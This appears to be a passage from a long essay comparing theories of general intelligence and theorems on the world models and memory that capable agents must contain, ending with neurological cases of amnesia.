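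Thórisson also reads Wang's definition as requiring a system to create new programs. On this reading, traditional software isn't intelligent because it can only run programs that people have written. Wang explains in *A General Theory of Intelligence Chapter 4. Self-Organizing Process* that his reasoning system, NARS, does not learn its intelligence, because its intelligence is the ability to learn. He compares NARS to a baby born with an adult body and no experience. In his theory, the ability to learn changes mainly through evolution. These views are compatible, because a system can write new programs without rewriting the part that writes them.

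François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes a different resource central, which is experience. It defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it has had, and how far it must generalise beyond that experience. Chollet includes these factors because a developer can produce great skill at almost any task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice. By this measure, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

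Chollet's theory also makes learning necessary by definition. A delegated worker that already knew how to handle every change that could occur during its six weeks could do the job perfectly without acquiring any skill. Its performance would not be evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, but an employer who wanted an accurate survey would have no reason to object.

Chollet's definition does not require resource control. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) interprets Chollet as comparing systems assuming unlimited data and computation. Unlimited data is an odd assumption for a measure that accounts for experience, but the definition does leave out computation. All else being equal, a learner that needs ten examples and a year of processing would count as more efficient than one that needs a hundred examples and a minute, though the explorer might prefer the second.

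The definition also does not require a system to set its own goals, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, or to modify itself, since a fixed learning procedure can be very efficient. The same paper warns against tying the definition too closely to the puzzles Chollet designed to test for intelligence, which are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. Doing so could mean measuring a talent for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a sensible middle position, expressing doubt that efficient learning is all there is to intelligence but accepting that it is one manifestation of it.

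### Axioms that allow exceptions

Thórisson and Minsky published their 2022 list of necessary components in a paper that presented ten "defeasible axioms of intelligence". Computer Weekly's *Icelandic researcher advocates for an overhaul of artificial intelligence* describes what the axioms require, and most of the requirements concern learning. A system must be able to learn about unfamiliar things without help. It must represent cause and effect, form hypotheses about the causes of anything new, and keep track of the arguments for and against them. Its learning must be cumulative, so that new evidence improves the models it already has. It should also be able to bring useful knowledge to a task at any moment, which comes close to resource control, since an explorer has little use for knowledge it can't find in time.

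Thórisson and Minsky want a system to "generate its own meaning" through reasoning and control. That may involve judging what matters to its goals, but it doesn't clearly require the system to choose those goals.

Thórisson has made stronger demands elsewhere. According to abstracts on his website, a 2012 paper calls attention mechanisms "an absolute necessity" for general machine intelligence, and a 2013 paper says an agent must have a built-in motivation to use its resources better. A 2015 paper holds that only a system that can program itself can operate in complex, changing surroundings without help from its designers.

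Thórisson's main evidence for self-programming is the AERA system. According to Computer Weekly, it began with two pages of code, observed people in a TV-style interview for 20 hours, and then wrote more than 100 pages of code that allowed it to play either the interviewer or the person interviewed. This is good evidence that a system can acquire such a skill by writing its own code. But he told the magazine that self-organising designs based on self-generated code were "the only way" to build the complex systems he has in mind, and one success can't show that. A language model can now conduct an interview, at least in text, without changing its weights while doing so.

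Calling an axiom "defeasible" takes away some of its authority, because an axiom is normally a starting point that people accept without proof. Edge's *Defeasibility* explains that an inference is defeasible if additional information could defeat it, and that this is true of all scientific claims. In this sense, Thórisson and Minsky concede only that they might be wrong. *Aristotle's Original Idea* (2025) describes a sense with larger consequences, in which a defeasible statement holds for the most part but fails in special contexts, as with someone who showers every morning unless there is no water.

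An axiom that is defeasible in this second sense can't support a claim of necessity, which allows no exceptions. Suppose an evaluator wanted to reject an explorer for lacking explicit models of cause and effect. The axiom would give the evaluator grounds for suspicion, but someone would still have to show that this explorer was not an exception.

### Where the theories disagree

The table shows what each theory implies for the four capabilities. For Thórisson and Minsky, it also marks which requirements come from Thórisson's other work.

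| Theory | Learning | Goal generation | Resource control | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Needed for a high score on ordinary reference machines | Not required; reward comes from outside | Not required; computation is free | Not required; AIXI's policy is fixed |
| Wang | Required by definition | Not in the definition; Thórisson would add it | Scarcity is part of the definition | New knowledge, but a fixed ability to learn |
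| Chollet | Required by definition | Not required | Not required; only experience counts | Not required |
| Thórisson and Minsky | Required, without assistance and cumulative | Own meaning; Thórisson elsewhere requires goals | Timely use of knowledge; Thórisson elsewhere requires attention | Thórisson elsewhere requires self-programming |

Learning has the most support, but less than the first column suggests. Wang and Chollet include learning in their definitions, and Thórisson and Minsky adopt it as an axiom. Because all four start by assuming that learning is needed, their agreement adds little support. Only Legg and Hutter's formula can be used to calculate whether learning improves performance, and the result depends on the reference machine.

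The theories disagree over resource control mostly because they assume different conditions. Legg and Hutter describe the best an agent could do with unlimited computation, while Wang asks what an agent can do with limited computation. They fill in the R of the template differently, so both can be right. Wang's assumption applies to the explorer and the delegated worker, because both run on finite computers. But this does not show that the system itself has to decide how to use them.

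The theories differ on which goals an agent should set for itself. Legg and Hutter fix the final goal and leave the means to the agent. Thórisson wants agents to invent constraints and subgoals, and he also calls the ability to "freely define, compare, and change goals" a hallmark of general intelligence. He argues that an agent has to form many subgoals to build up useful knowledge. That is a fair argument for subgoals, but it doesn't show that an agent needs new final goals. He and Helgasson also held that a fully autonomous system should make its own goals and decide whether to accept anyone else's, but none of these theories derives that requirement.

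Whether a theory of intelligence requires self-modification depends on where one draws the line between a system's knowledge and its machinery. AIXI changes only its record of the past. NARS revises its knowledge but keeps the same way of learning, and AERA writes code and then runs it. All three are designed to learn, so a theory that required AERA's method would have to explain why the other two wouldn't work. Nobody can build AIXI, but that objection doesn't apply to NARS.

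### What would make a theory acceptable

Researchers would first have to agree on what they are trying to explain. In his online introduction, Wang sorts the field's aims into five kinds: reproducing the brain's structure, human behaviour, the capability to solve certain problems, a set of cognitive functions, or a general principle of rationality. He writes that the best way to achieve one of these is usually a poor way to achieve the others. He also distinguishes AIXI, whose generality means solving every computable problem, from NARS, which can try to solve any problem it can represent. Because researchers have not agreed on the goal, he regards claims that someone has achieved AGI as personal opinions.

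It is hard to define something properly before understanding it, and hard to study it without some definition. Thórisson recommends treating early definitions as searchlights that direct attention to important aspects of a subject, and improving those definitions as soon as possible. He warns that a poor definition can lead researchers to study something else without noticing. If psychologists defined cognitive development as the difference between a person's abilities on two dates, they would end up comparing test scores and miss the process of growth.

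*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) suggests evaluating generality directly instead of treating intelligence as a hidden trait behind good performance. This would work well for an employer, who cares about the range of jobs a worker can do. But a measure of generality, like Legg and Hutter's score, would not show which internal capabilities the worker needs.

An accepted theory would also have to derive its requirements, so that anyone who rejected a conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Legg and Hutter give a mathematical theory but don't specify the agent's internal structure, while Thórisson and Minsky describe that structure without a comparable proof. A few theorems do establish one internal requirement, that an agent that performs well must have a model of the world, but they need extra assumptions.

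Finally, the theory would have to make predictions that could fail. According to Computer Weekly, Thórisson has long maintained that the field's dominant methods cannot produce genuine machine intelligence, and he expects different ones to replace artificial neural networks over about three decades. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models already have human-level intelligence. This would refute the first part of his prediction if they meant the same thing by intelligence as he does, but they don't, so he can accept everything they report about the models' performance and keep his prediction.

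*AGI as Second Being* (2025) argues that an account of intelligence becomes dogma unless it has criteria that people can test and in principle falsify. It proposes observing what a system does when rules or data conflict. This would be a real test only if someone decided beforehand which responses count as failures. Bakshi goes further by making five predictions, each naming a family of benchmarks and a result that would disconfirm it.

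Bakshi also gives an argument that would rule out the simplest kind of theory. He places the requirements for general intelligence at several levels, including computation, human development, law and economic incentives. He argues that no level reduces to another, because many different arrangements at a lower level can produce the same thing at a higher one. He concludes that neither a single advance in design nor more scaling (training larger models on more data with more computation) could produce AGI.

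The premise is plausible but doesn't rule out a theory at one of the higher levels. Steam, air and a metal bar can all drive a heat engine, yet Carnot found a requirement that applied to all of them. If Bakshi is right, there may have to be several theories, each with its own list of requirements. His definition also favours some lists over others, because it describes general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain "given sufficient time and information" and so excludes shortages of either, which Wang considers essential.

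*How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, an older paper by Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, asked how far efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics. The question is still open. In 2026, Ganguli wrote that the basic science is at an early stage, as did Poggio and Gabrieli. According to Wang, one challenge for approaches like AIXI and his own NARS is that intelligence may have too many aspects for a single theory to explain. A general theory may still be possible, but these sources give little reason to expect an accepted one soon.

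### Machines built without a theory

Many engineers would say that the choice of theory doesn't matter, because machines keep improving without one. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI has progressed reliably through more computation, and much less through knowledge researchers built in by hand. Bakshi considers this essay the clearest statement of the view he opposes, and notes that later research on scaling gave it numerical support. If more computation eventually produces a delegated worker that does its job, that will have happened without anyone needing to settle the dispute between Wang and Chollet first.

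This may well be correct as a prediction about how such machines will come about. But a working machine shows only that its features together are enough for what it does in the conditions where it works, not that each feature is required. Each of the four capabilities can be present or absent, which gives sixteen combinations, and a successful machine with all four shows only that one of them works. A failed machine isn't conclusive either. If a machine without self-modification fails in its third week, the cause could be a poor memory or a badly written instruction rather than the missing capability.

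Engineers can produce counterexamples to a proposed requirement without a theory of intelligence. For example, question-answering systems already answer a wide range of questions well without changing their weights at run time, so that ability doesn't require such changes. People who build machines by trial and error are therefore likely to shorten the list of requirements, even if they have no interest in it.

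The lack of a theory matters less when people can test the system well in the conditions where they will use it. An employer can give a delegated worker a six-week trial on an old survey and compare the result with what is now known. The explorer's makers can't rehearse a landing in a place nobody has seen, so they need a reason to think that what worked in the desert will work on the sea floor.

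## Using theorems that derive internal structure from performance

Several researchers have proved theorems that start from how well an agent performs on stated tasks in a stated kind of environment and derive what must be true inside the agent. The proofs don't need a definition of intelligence, so the required capabilities can't have been built into one. These theorems are the strongest evidence available that some capabilities are necessary. So far they mainly cover memory and a world model, which is information that predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation.

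### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to show that a device must model a system to keep it under control. Engineers had treated such modeling as optional. Conant and Ashby hoped that neurologists could also use the result to learn what a brain must do to keep an organism alive.

In the theorem's set-up, a system can be in various states, a regulator responds to each state with an action, and the state and action together determine the outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome vary least. Variation is measured by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more evenly spread.

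To prove the theorem, suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes. Always taking the action whose outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so this regulator can't be the best. All the actions a best regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can use just one of them. The simplest best regulator has exactly one action for each state, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model.

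A trivial policy can satisfy that definition. Suppose a caretaker has to keep a gallery dark. Closing the shutters works in any weather, so the simplest perfect caretaker closes them every day. This policy assigns one action to each state of the weather, as the theorem requires, but nobody could learn about the weather by studying the caretaker. The proof also lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a device that copies its input to its output can count as a model. Conant and Ashby themselves pointed out that a needlessly complicated regulator can be just as good without being a model, so the word "every" in their title is wrong.

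In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) says the original good regulator paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" of any paper on mathematics. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) calls the main result correct but trivial. In *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, Harwood (2024) counts more than 1,700 citations of the paper and says people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

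*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) is the first of two interesting repairs. It changes what counts as a model. It defines an agent as a good regulator if the agent and its environment, once they start in suitable states, stay within an acceptable range forever, as when a thermostat holds a room between 19°C and 25°C. It proves that an observer can always interpret any such agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensors change. The theorem is sound but requires almost nothing of the regulator. The beliefs may be trivial, and two observers may attribute different beliefs to the same agent.

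Wentworth kept the ordinary meaning of "model" and looked for conditions that force a regulator to have one. The caretaker needed no model because it had only one task. Suppose instead that the explorer surveys its landing site in the morning and learns only in the afternoon, when it can no longer look around, whether it has to drill, shelter or find a route. Suppose also that the possible tasks vary so much that any difference in what the survey implies about the site would change the best action for at least one of them. The explorer then has to keep everything the survey implied about the site. If it keeps no more than that, to save memory, what it keeps is equivalent to a probability for each possible state of the site.

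### A choice that reveals a probability

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also starts from varied tasks, and its theorem gives a quantitative result. The theorem applies to any agent that is competent enough, however its makers designed or trained it.

The environment has a finite number of states. At each step, the agent sees the current state and takes one of at least two actions. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. These transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any set of estimates of the transition probabilities whose errors stay within a stated limit.

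A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either carry out a fixed series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a composite goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

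The agent may fall short of the best possible policy by at most a fraction δ, called its failure rate, on any goal up to depth n. If the best policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

Suppose the explorer is at the foot of a sandy slope, and each attempt to drive up has a 30% chance of reaching the top. An observer who can't see inside the robot wants to know whether it represents that probability internally. The observer sets a goal that the robot can meet in either of two ways: signal left and then reach the top at most k times in ten attempts, or signal right and then reach it more than k times. Either way, it must make all ten attempts, starting each from the foot of the slope. The robot can't change its chance of reaching the top on each attempt, so its chance of meeting the goal depends on which signal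 it chooses.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left when k reaches 3, which gives the hidden probability, three in ten. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch there too. If it signalled left at k = 2, its chance of success would be at most 38%, but it needs nine-tenths of the best possible 62%, or about 56%. Only a failure rate of about 0.38 or more would allow that mistake. By asking such questions about every state, action and outcome, the observer can reconstruct all the transition probabilities without seeing the agent's code or weights.

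### How accurate the model has to be

The switch generally won't fall exactly on the right fraction. Let k* be the number at which the agent switches, N the number of attempts and p the true probability. Because the agent is competent, the chance of k* or more successes and the chance of k* or fewer are each at least (1−δ)/(2−δ). The number of successes has mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1−p)), so Chebyshev's inequality limits how far k* can be from the mean with that much probability still on either side. Therefore k*/N is within √(p(1−p)/(N(1−δ))) of p.

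Each attempt consists of two simple goals, taking the action in the right state and getting a particular outcome. The opening signal is one more, so the depth is n = 2N + 1. In terms of depth, the bound is

> error ≤ √(2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.75 at depth 2, which is useless because no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by more than 0.5. It falls to 0.11 at depth 51 (25 attempts) and 0.05 at depth 201 (100 attempts). Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has to contain a good model if its goals are long enough, because the error is at most 0.05 at depth 2,001.

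The theorem requires much less knowledge of rare events. If an accident has a probability of one in a thousand, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 201 may misjudge that probability by about 0.003, so it can treat the accident as impossible. This is a serious gap for the explorer, since a rare accident may end its mission.

A related problem is that the theorem assumes every state can be reached from every other. This guarantees that the robot can always return to the foot of the slope, but it also rules out irreversible mistakes, such as falling off a cliff that the explorer cannot climb back up. Thórisson and Helgasson's argument that the explorer needs prediction relied on such a cliff, so the theorem does not prove their argument right, although the conclusions are similar.

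### Agents with only immediate goals

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose every goal must be met at the next step need not contain a model, even if it performs perfectly. To choose well, it only has to know which action is most likely to work. If it prefers the left path to the right one, the left path is at least as likely to lead to the goal, but both could work nearly always or hardly ever. Observing its choices therefore doesn't narrow down the probability that any particular action will work.

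Whether this exempts the question-answering system depends on whether we count its whole answer or each word as one action, and the theorem doesn't settle which is right. The system finishes its job in one exchange, so its goal is immediate if the whole answer is one action. But it writes word by word, and the parts of a long proof or a working computer program must fit together, so its goal isn't immediate if each word is an action.

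Richens and colleagues also tried their method on simulated agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most 5 possible outcomes for each action in each state. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. For each amount of experience, the researchers trained ten agents and queried them with goals whose maximum depth ranged from 10 to 600.

The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171, for the least experienced agents at depth 10, to 0.031 for the most experienced at depths of 200 and above. Experience mattered more than longer questions. Agents with 500 steps of experience still had an error of 0.155 at depth 600, because longer questions can't recover knowledge that an agent doesn't have.

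Every agent failed completely on some goals, which is worse than the theorem allows, yet the method still recovered a fairly accurate model, so it is more robust than the proof guarantees. However, the agents were model-based, meaning they built an explicit model from their experience and planned with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from an agent's choices. It can't show that an agent without an explicit model would also contain a model. That claim is more interesting, and only the proof supports it.

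### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

The bound is weaker if the agent can choose randomly. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.08 at depth 201, compared with 0.11 and 0.05 before. The failure rate must also be below one half. An agent that chooses its signal by a fair coin toss, and does everything else properly, succeeds half the time on every either-or goal. That is always at least half as good as the best policy, yet we can learn nothing from its signals.

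Hidden states make no further difference to the bound, even if the agent can't see anything. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that it happens because the goals have no time limit. A robot that moves at random will eventually reach the foot of the slope and try to drive up it as many times as the goal requires, even if it never notices that it has done so. Moving at random is therefore optimal for everything except choosing the opening signal, and choosing the signal well depends on knowing the probability.

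Cifuentes warns that if the goals concerned what the agent observes rather than the true states, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. Both changes would make the goals more realistic, since an employer wants results that the worker can recognise and finish on time. The extension to random choice is solid, but the extension to hidden states depends heavily on an unusual kind of goal.

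The original proof uses enormously complicated goals, which even a very capable agent might be unable to handle. For example, "at most 50 successes in 100 attempts" offers a separate alternative for every order in which the successes could come, more than 10^29 in all. Cifuentes also answered this objection by showing that, for agents that don't choose at random, goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as three successes in a row or one failure. If the agent is close to switching between those two, p³ must be close to 1 − p, so p is about 0.68.

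### Average regret and the need for memory

Regret is the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible performance. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, defines normalized regret as

> δ = 1 − V/V*

where V is the agent's probability of success and V* is the highest probability that any policy could reach. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time when 80% is possible has a regret of 0.25. The failure rate in the 2025 theorem is an upper limit on regret for each goal separately. Nayebi requires only that regret be low on average over a family of goals, so the agent may fail badly at some of them.

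The proofs treat each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one side has an 80% chance of winning and the agent backs the other side one time in ten. It then wins 74% of the time, for a regret of 0.075. Conversely, a regret of 0.075 shows that the agent backs the wrong side one time in ten. When the chances are nearly even, backing the wrong side barely raises regret, so low regret shows little about how often the agent does it.

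With this method, Nayebi showed that an agent with low average regret, in an environment it can fully see, contains estimates of the transition probabilities that are accurate on average. The weaker assumption is more realistic, but in a large environment, a low average error may require hardly any knowledge. In an environment with 1,000 states, for example, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.001. Estimating them all as zero would give an average error of only 0.001.

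The result about memory is new. Suppose a journal's search page looks the same whether or not the delegated worker has already copied the latest results, and the worker has to bet on whether copying them now will create duplicates. The chance of duplicates is 80% if it has copied them before and 20% if it hasn't. A worker that remembers whether it has copied them can win 80% of these bets, but one that can't tell the two situations apart has to bet the same way in both. If the situations are equally common, it wins half the time and has a regret of 0.375.

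Nayebi proved that this holds generally. If an agent's memory is the same after two different histories, and some test requires confident, opposite bets after them, the agent can't avoid regret. The more often this happens, the higher its regret must be. An agent with low enough regret must therefore have a memory that distinguishes such histories. Nayebi calls this memory "belief-like" because it must preserve the differences that matter for predicting what the agent will observe next.

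The memory can take any form, and a file of saved notes would be enough for the worker. The worker doesn't need memory if the environment keeps the record. If the search page marked the results as already copied, the two situations would look different, and the worker could bet correctly without remembering anything. Similarly, an explorer doesn't have to remember where it has been while it can still see its tracks in the sand.

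Nayebi also found that good performance doesn't show whether an agent knows the exact probability of a hidden fact. If the fact has a 60% chance of being true in one environment and a 90% chance in another, the best bet is the same in both, so an agent can bet perfectly without knowing which probability is right. To learn what probability the agent assigns, an observer has to offer it choices between betting on the fact and entering lotteries with known odds, and see where it switches.

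The agent also doesn't have to know what would have happened if it had acted differently. For example, a coin toss could decide what happens next in two worlds, with a button that does nothing in the first and reverses the toss in the second. Heads comes up half the time in both worlds, whether or not the agent presses the button, so their transition probabilities are identical. But if the agent leaves the button alone and sees heads, pressing it would have produced heads in the first world but tails in the second. An explorer could perform perfectly on all these tests and still be unable to work out, after breaking a wheel, whether another route would have prevented the damage.

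Nayebi's claim about modularity, the division of a system into specialised parts, needs more caution. Suppose the tests fall into separate groups, such as tests about journals and tests about chemistry. As average regret approaches zero, the agent's memory must keep the important distinctions within every group. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but the name implies more than the proof established. A single undivided memory could keep all these distinctions, so the result doesn't show that the system needs separate modules.

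A similar worry applies to the whole treatment of hidden states. The agent's only decision in these tests is how to bet on what it will observe after a prescribed series of actions. Unsurprisingly, an agent that predicts well must contain whatever good prediction requires. The result about memory is still useful, because it measures how much worse an agent does when it forgets. But applying it to the delegated worker requires showing that keeping a survey accurate involves predictions of this kind.

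### What the theorems leave open

Putting the 2025 result into the template for claims of necessity makes it easier to compare with the four capabilities. The result covers every agent, whatever its resources (R), that has a failure rate of at most δ on composite goals up to depth n (T). The environment must be finite, fully visible and unchanging, with no irreversible steps (E). Under these conditions, the agent's policy contains the environment's transition probabilities to within a stated error (C). This is strict logical necessity, which is rare among claims about what agents need, but C includes none of the four capabilities.

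The proof doesn't show that an agent needs to generate goals, because the observer supplies every goal, including the order of its parts. It doesn't require self-modification either, since the policy is a fixed function from histories and goals to actions. The agent's computation is unlimited, as it is for AIXI.

Richens and colleagues proved that a capable agent's policy contains the information in a model of its environment, but not that the agent learned it, although they write that it "must have learned" one. Programmers who already knew the probabilities could have put them in by hand. Cifuentes' blind agent, for example, has to contain the probabilities but could never have learned them from its own observations. Since the environment never changes, an agent that did learn them in training could stop learning afterwards. Richens and colleagues do expect agents to need some learning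 at run time where nobody can work out beforehand how an environment behaves, but that argument is separate from the proof.

The model does not have to be a separate part of the system. Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table with an entry for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem if its entries were good enough, because an observer could work out the transition probabilities from them. The paper's title in the conference proceedings is *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result better than "need", which could suggest that designers have to build the model as a component.

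According to Richens and colleagues, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit representations of it. They conclude instead that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. They have proved, for their setting, that such an agent must contain the information a world model would hold. They haven't proved that it must have a separate model that it consults, so the theorem doesn't refute Brooks's proposal if he meant only that such a model is unnecessary, as his phrase "explicit representations" suggests.

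Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers apply "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and several other things, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. If the term is used this loosely, the claim that every capable agent has a world model would be nearly uninformative. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring estimates that an observer can compare with the true probabilities, which also makes their theorem stronger than Conant and Ashby's.

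It is still uncertain how far the result applies to real jobs, because employers don't ask workers to make a search fail at most 30 times in 100. Richens and colleagues think that other kinds of task would probably also require an agent to have a model, and this seems likely for long jobs in which early choices limit later ones. Nayebi summarizes the general lesson as "Necessity is task-relative", meaning that different tests require different internal structure, and a test can't force an agent to make distinctions that the test never checks.

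An evaluator can use these results only to reason from performance to internal structure. If a system reliably achieves many varied goals that take many steps, it very probably contains a good deal of information about how its environment works. This holds even if its design has no component called a world model, so it would be a mistake to reject a system for lacking one.

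## Testing the case for learning

The theorems show that a capable agent must contain knowledge of its environment, but not that it acquired that knowledge itself. Whether it must also learn depends partly on what "learning" means, and people use the word for at least four things.

Developers train a system before anyone uses it, which for a language model means setting its weights. Once in use, the model can adapt to its context, the text it can take in at one time. If someone pastes in the rules of an invented card game, the model can play by them until that text leaves the context. A system can also write notes to a file or database and read them back weeks later. Its weights can also keep changing while it is in use, so that experience alters the model itself.

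*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents in professional jobs, includes a formula that separates the last two:

> (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is everything the agent keeps outside them, e is new experience, and U is the procedure that updates the agent. If the weights are frozen, U changes only s. An agent can therefore make lasting improvements through experience while its model stays as the developers released it.

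Training before use is the easiest of the four to judge. Language models depend on it, since one with random weights would produce gibberish. But we cannot derive that every system needs training, because a lookup table could contain the same knowledge. Developers also do the training before the system runs. Training is therefore a practical necessity for builders who know no other way to put so much knowledge into a machine.

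It is almost trivial to show that a system must adapt to the information in front of it. If the facts that determine the right action arrive only after the system is built, its action has to depend on those facts. A question-answering system that ignored the question, for example, would be useless. The dispute is about what the system must retain once the information is gone.

### A world that changes

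Suppose a delegated worker checks a journal for new papers every day for 42 days. The site has two pages, A and B, and the worker has time to open only one each day. The journal posts papers on four days out of five, at random, and removes them at midnight. They appear on page A at first, but after day 14 the journal may redesign its site and post them on page B instead.

The table gives the expected number of days on which three different workers find papers.

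| Worker | Papers stay on A | Papers move to B after day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Always opens A | 33.6 | 11.2 |
| Tosses a coin each day | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Starts with A and changes page after any day without papers | 28.1 | 27.7 |

The last worker learns in a crude way. If the site never changes, the worker loses about five and a half days by learning, because it leaves the right page whenever the journal has a quiet day. It gains more than sixteen days if the site is redesigned. Learning is therefore better only if the chance of a redesign is above about one in four.

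A fixed policy can handle a changing world if it has some memory, though people often say otherwise. The worker that learns also follows a fixed rule, and it only has to remember which page to open next, which a one-word note could record. A policy that neither changes nor remembers anything fails unless the employer sends a message on the day of the redesign. The need for memory therefore also depends on whether someone else is watching the site and will report changes.

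The example is easy because the makers knew there were only two pages. Real sites change in ways nobody lists beforehand, so the worker also needs enough general competence to work out where the papers have gone. Training before use can provide that competence, and the note then only has to record the answer.

### A world too large to store

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed argue that learning must continue even without such changes. Their "big world hypothesis" (2024) is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. An agent therefore can't store the best response to every situation and should keep adjusting approximate responses. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "small agent, big world" frame.

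Continued adjustment can help even if the world never changes. Sutton, Koop and Silver showed this in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, using a simple prediction problem and computer Go. They compared algorithms that settle on one solution with algorithms that keep following whatever works best at the moment, which they call tracking. Suppose the explorer crosses alternating 100-metre stretches of firm and loose soil that look identical, and it can store only one prediction. If it always predicts firm soil, it is right half the time. If it tracks the soil by predicting that the next metre will be like the last, it is wrong only on the first metre of each stretch, so it is right 99% of the time.

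A bigger computer may not remove the problem. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, notes that more computation also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to store. The thesis contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis", which suggests that training in sufficiently varied simulations could converge on the processes that generate reality. An agent trained that way could work in the real world immediately. But even an explorer that knew all the general laws of geology would still have to find out where the nearest cliff was and remember it.

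Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, tried to express the argument mathematically. They treat the agent as a program running inside a larger computation, which is its world. Because the world is always larger than the agent, the agent is always limited by its capacity. In their setting, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal.

That last result depends on the agent's objective, "interactivity", which is to keep behaving in increasingly complex ways that it can still predict from its own past. In their experiments, they measure this by how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors compared with a copy that has stopped learning, so agents that stop learning do badly almost by definition. The premise that capacity is limited is sound, but an employer who wants an accurate survey has a different objective.

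*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning problems as those in which the best agents never stop learning. According to *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that reinforcement learning systems should keep learning after deployment, whether a problem is of this kind depends on which policies the agent can reach and how it learns. In the journal example, if the only available policies are "always open A" and "always open B", and the papers keep moving, the best agent has to keep changing its policy. If "change page after a day without papers" is also available, an agent can adopt it and never change policy again. The big world argument therefore makes a good case that experience must keep changing something inside the system, but it doesn't show that the policy or the weights have to change.

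### What people lose with their memory

Cases from neurology show what a person can and can't do after losing a capability. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville treated H.M., a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy, by removing tissue from both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. Scoville and Milner (1957) reported in *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* that H.M.'s IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, but that he scored 67 on a memory scale with an average of 100. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting better at them. His mother had to tell him where to find the lawnmower he had used the day before, and half an hour after lunch he could not remember having eaten.

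Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) followed up his case and found that he had a simple job in a rehabilitation centre, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays. After six months he could not describe the job, the place or the route there. He lived with family and later in a nursing home.

H.M. had lost the ability to form lasting new memories of facts and events, but he could still learn in some ways. He kept most of what he had learned before the operation. He could hold the number 584 in mind for a quarter of an hour by constantly rehearsing it, and he got better at drawing in a mirror over three days, although each day he had no memory of having tried it before.

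An intelligence test resembles the question-answering system's job, because each item supplies its own material and takes only minutes. H.M. did well on such tests, but he could not have kept a literature survey up to date for six weeks. His case is good evidence that the two targets require different capabilities, at least in people.

Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues (1997) reported on three young people who had suffered hippocampal damage at birth or in childhood. All three attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. Yet they remembered so little of daily events that they could not be left alone. General knowledge can evidently build up over years in someone who can't remember the events of a single day, but living independently depends heavily on remembering them.

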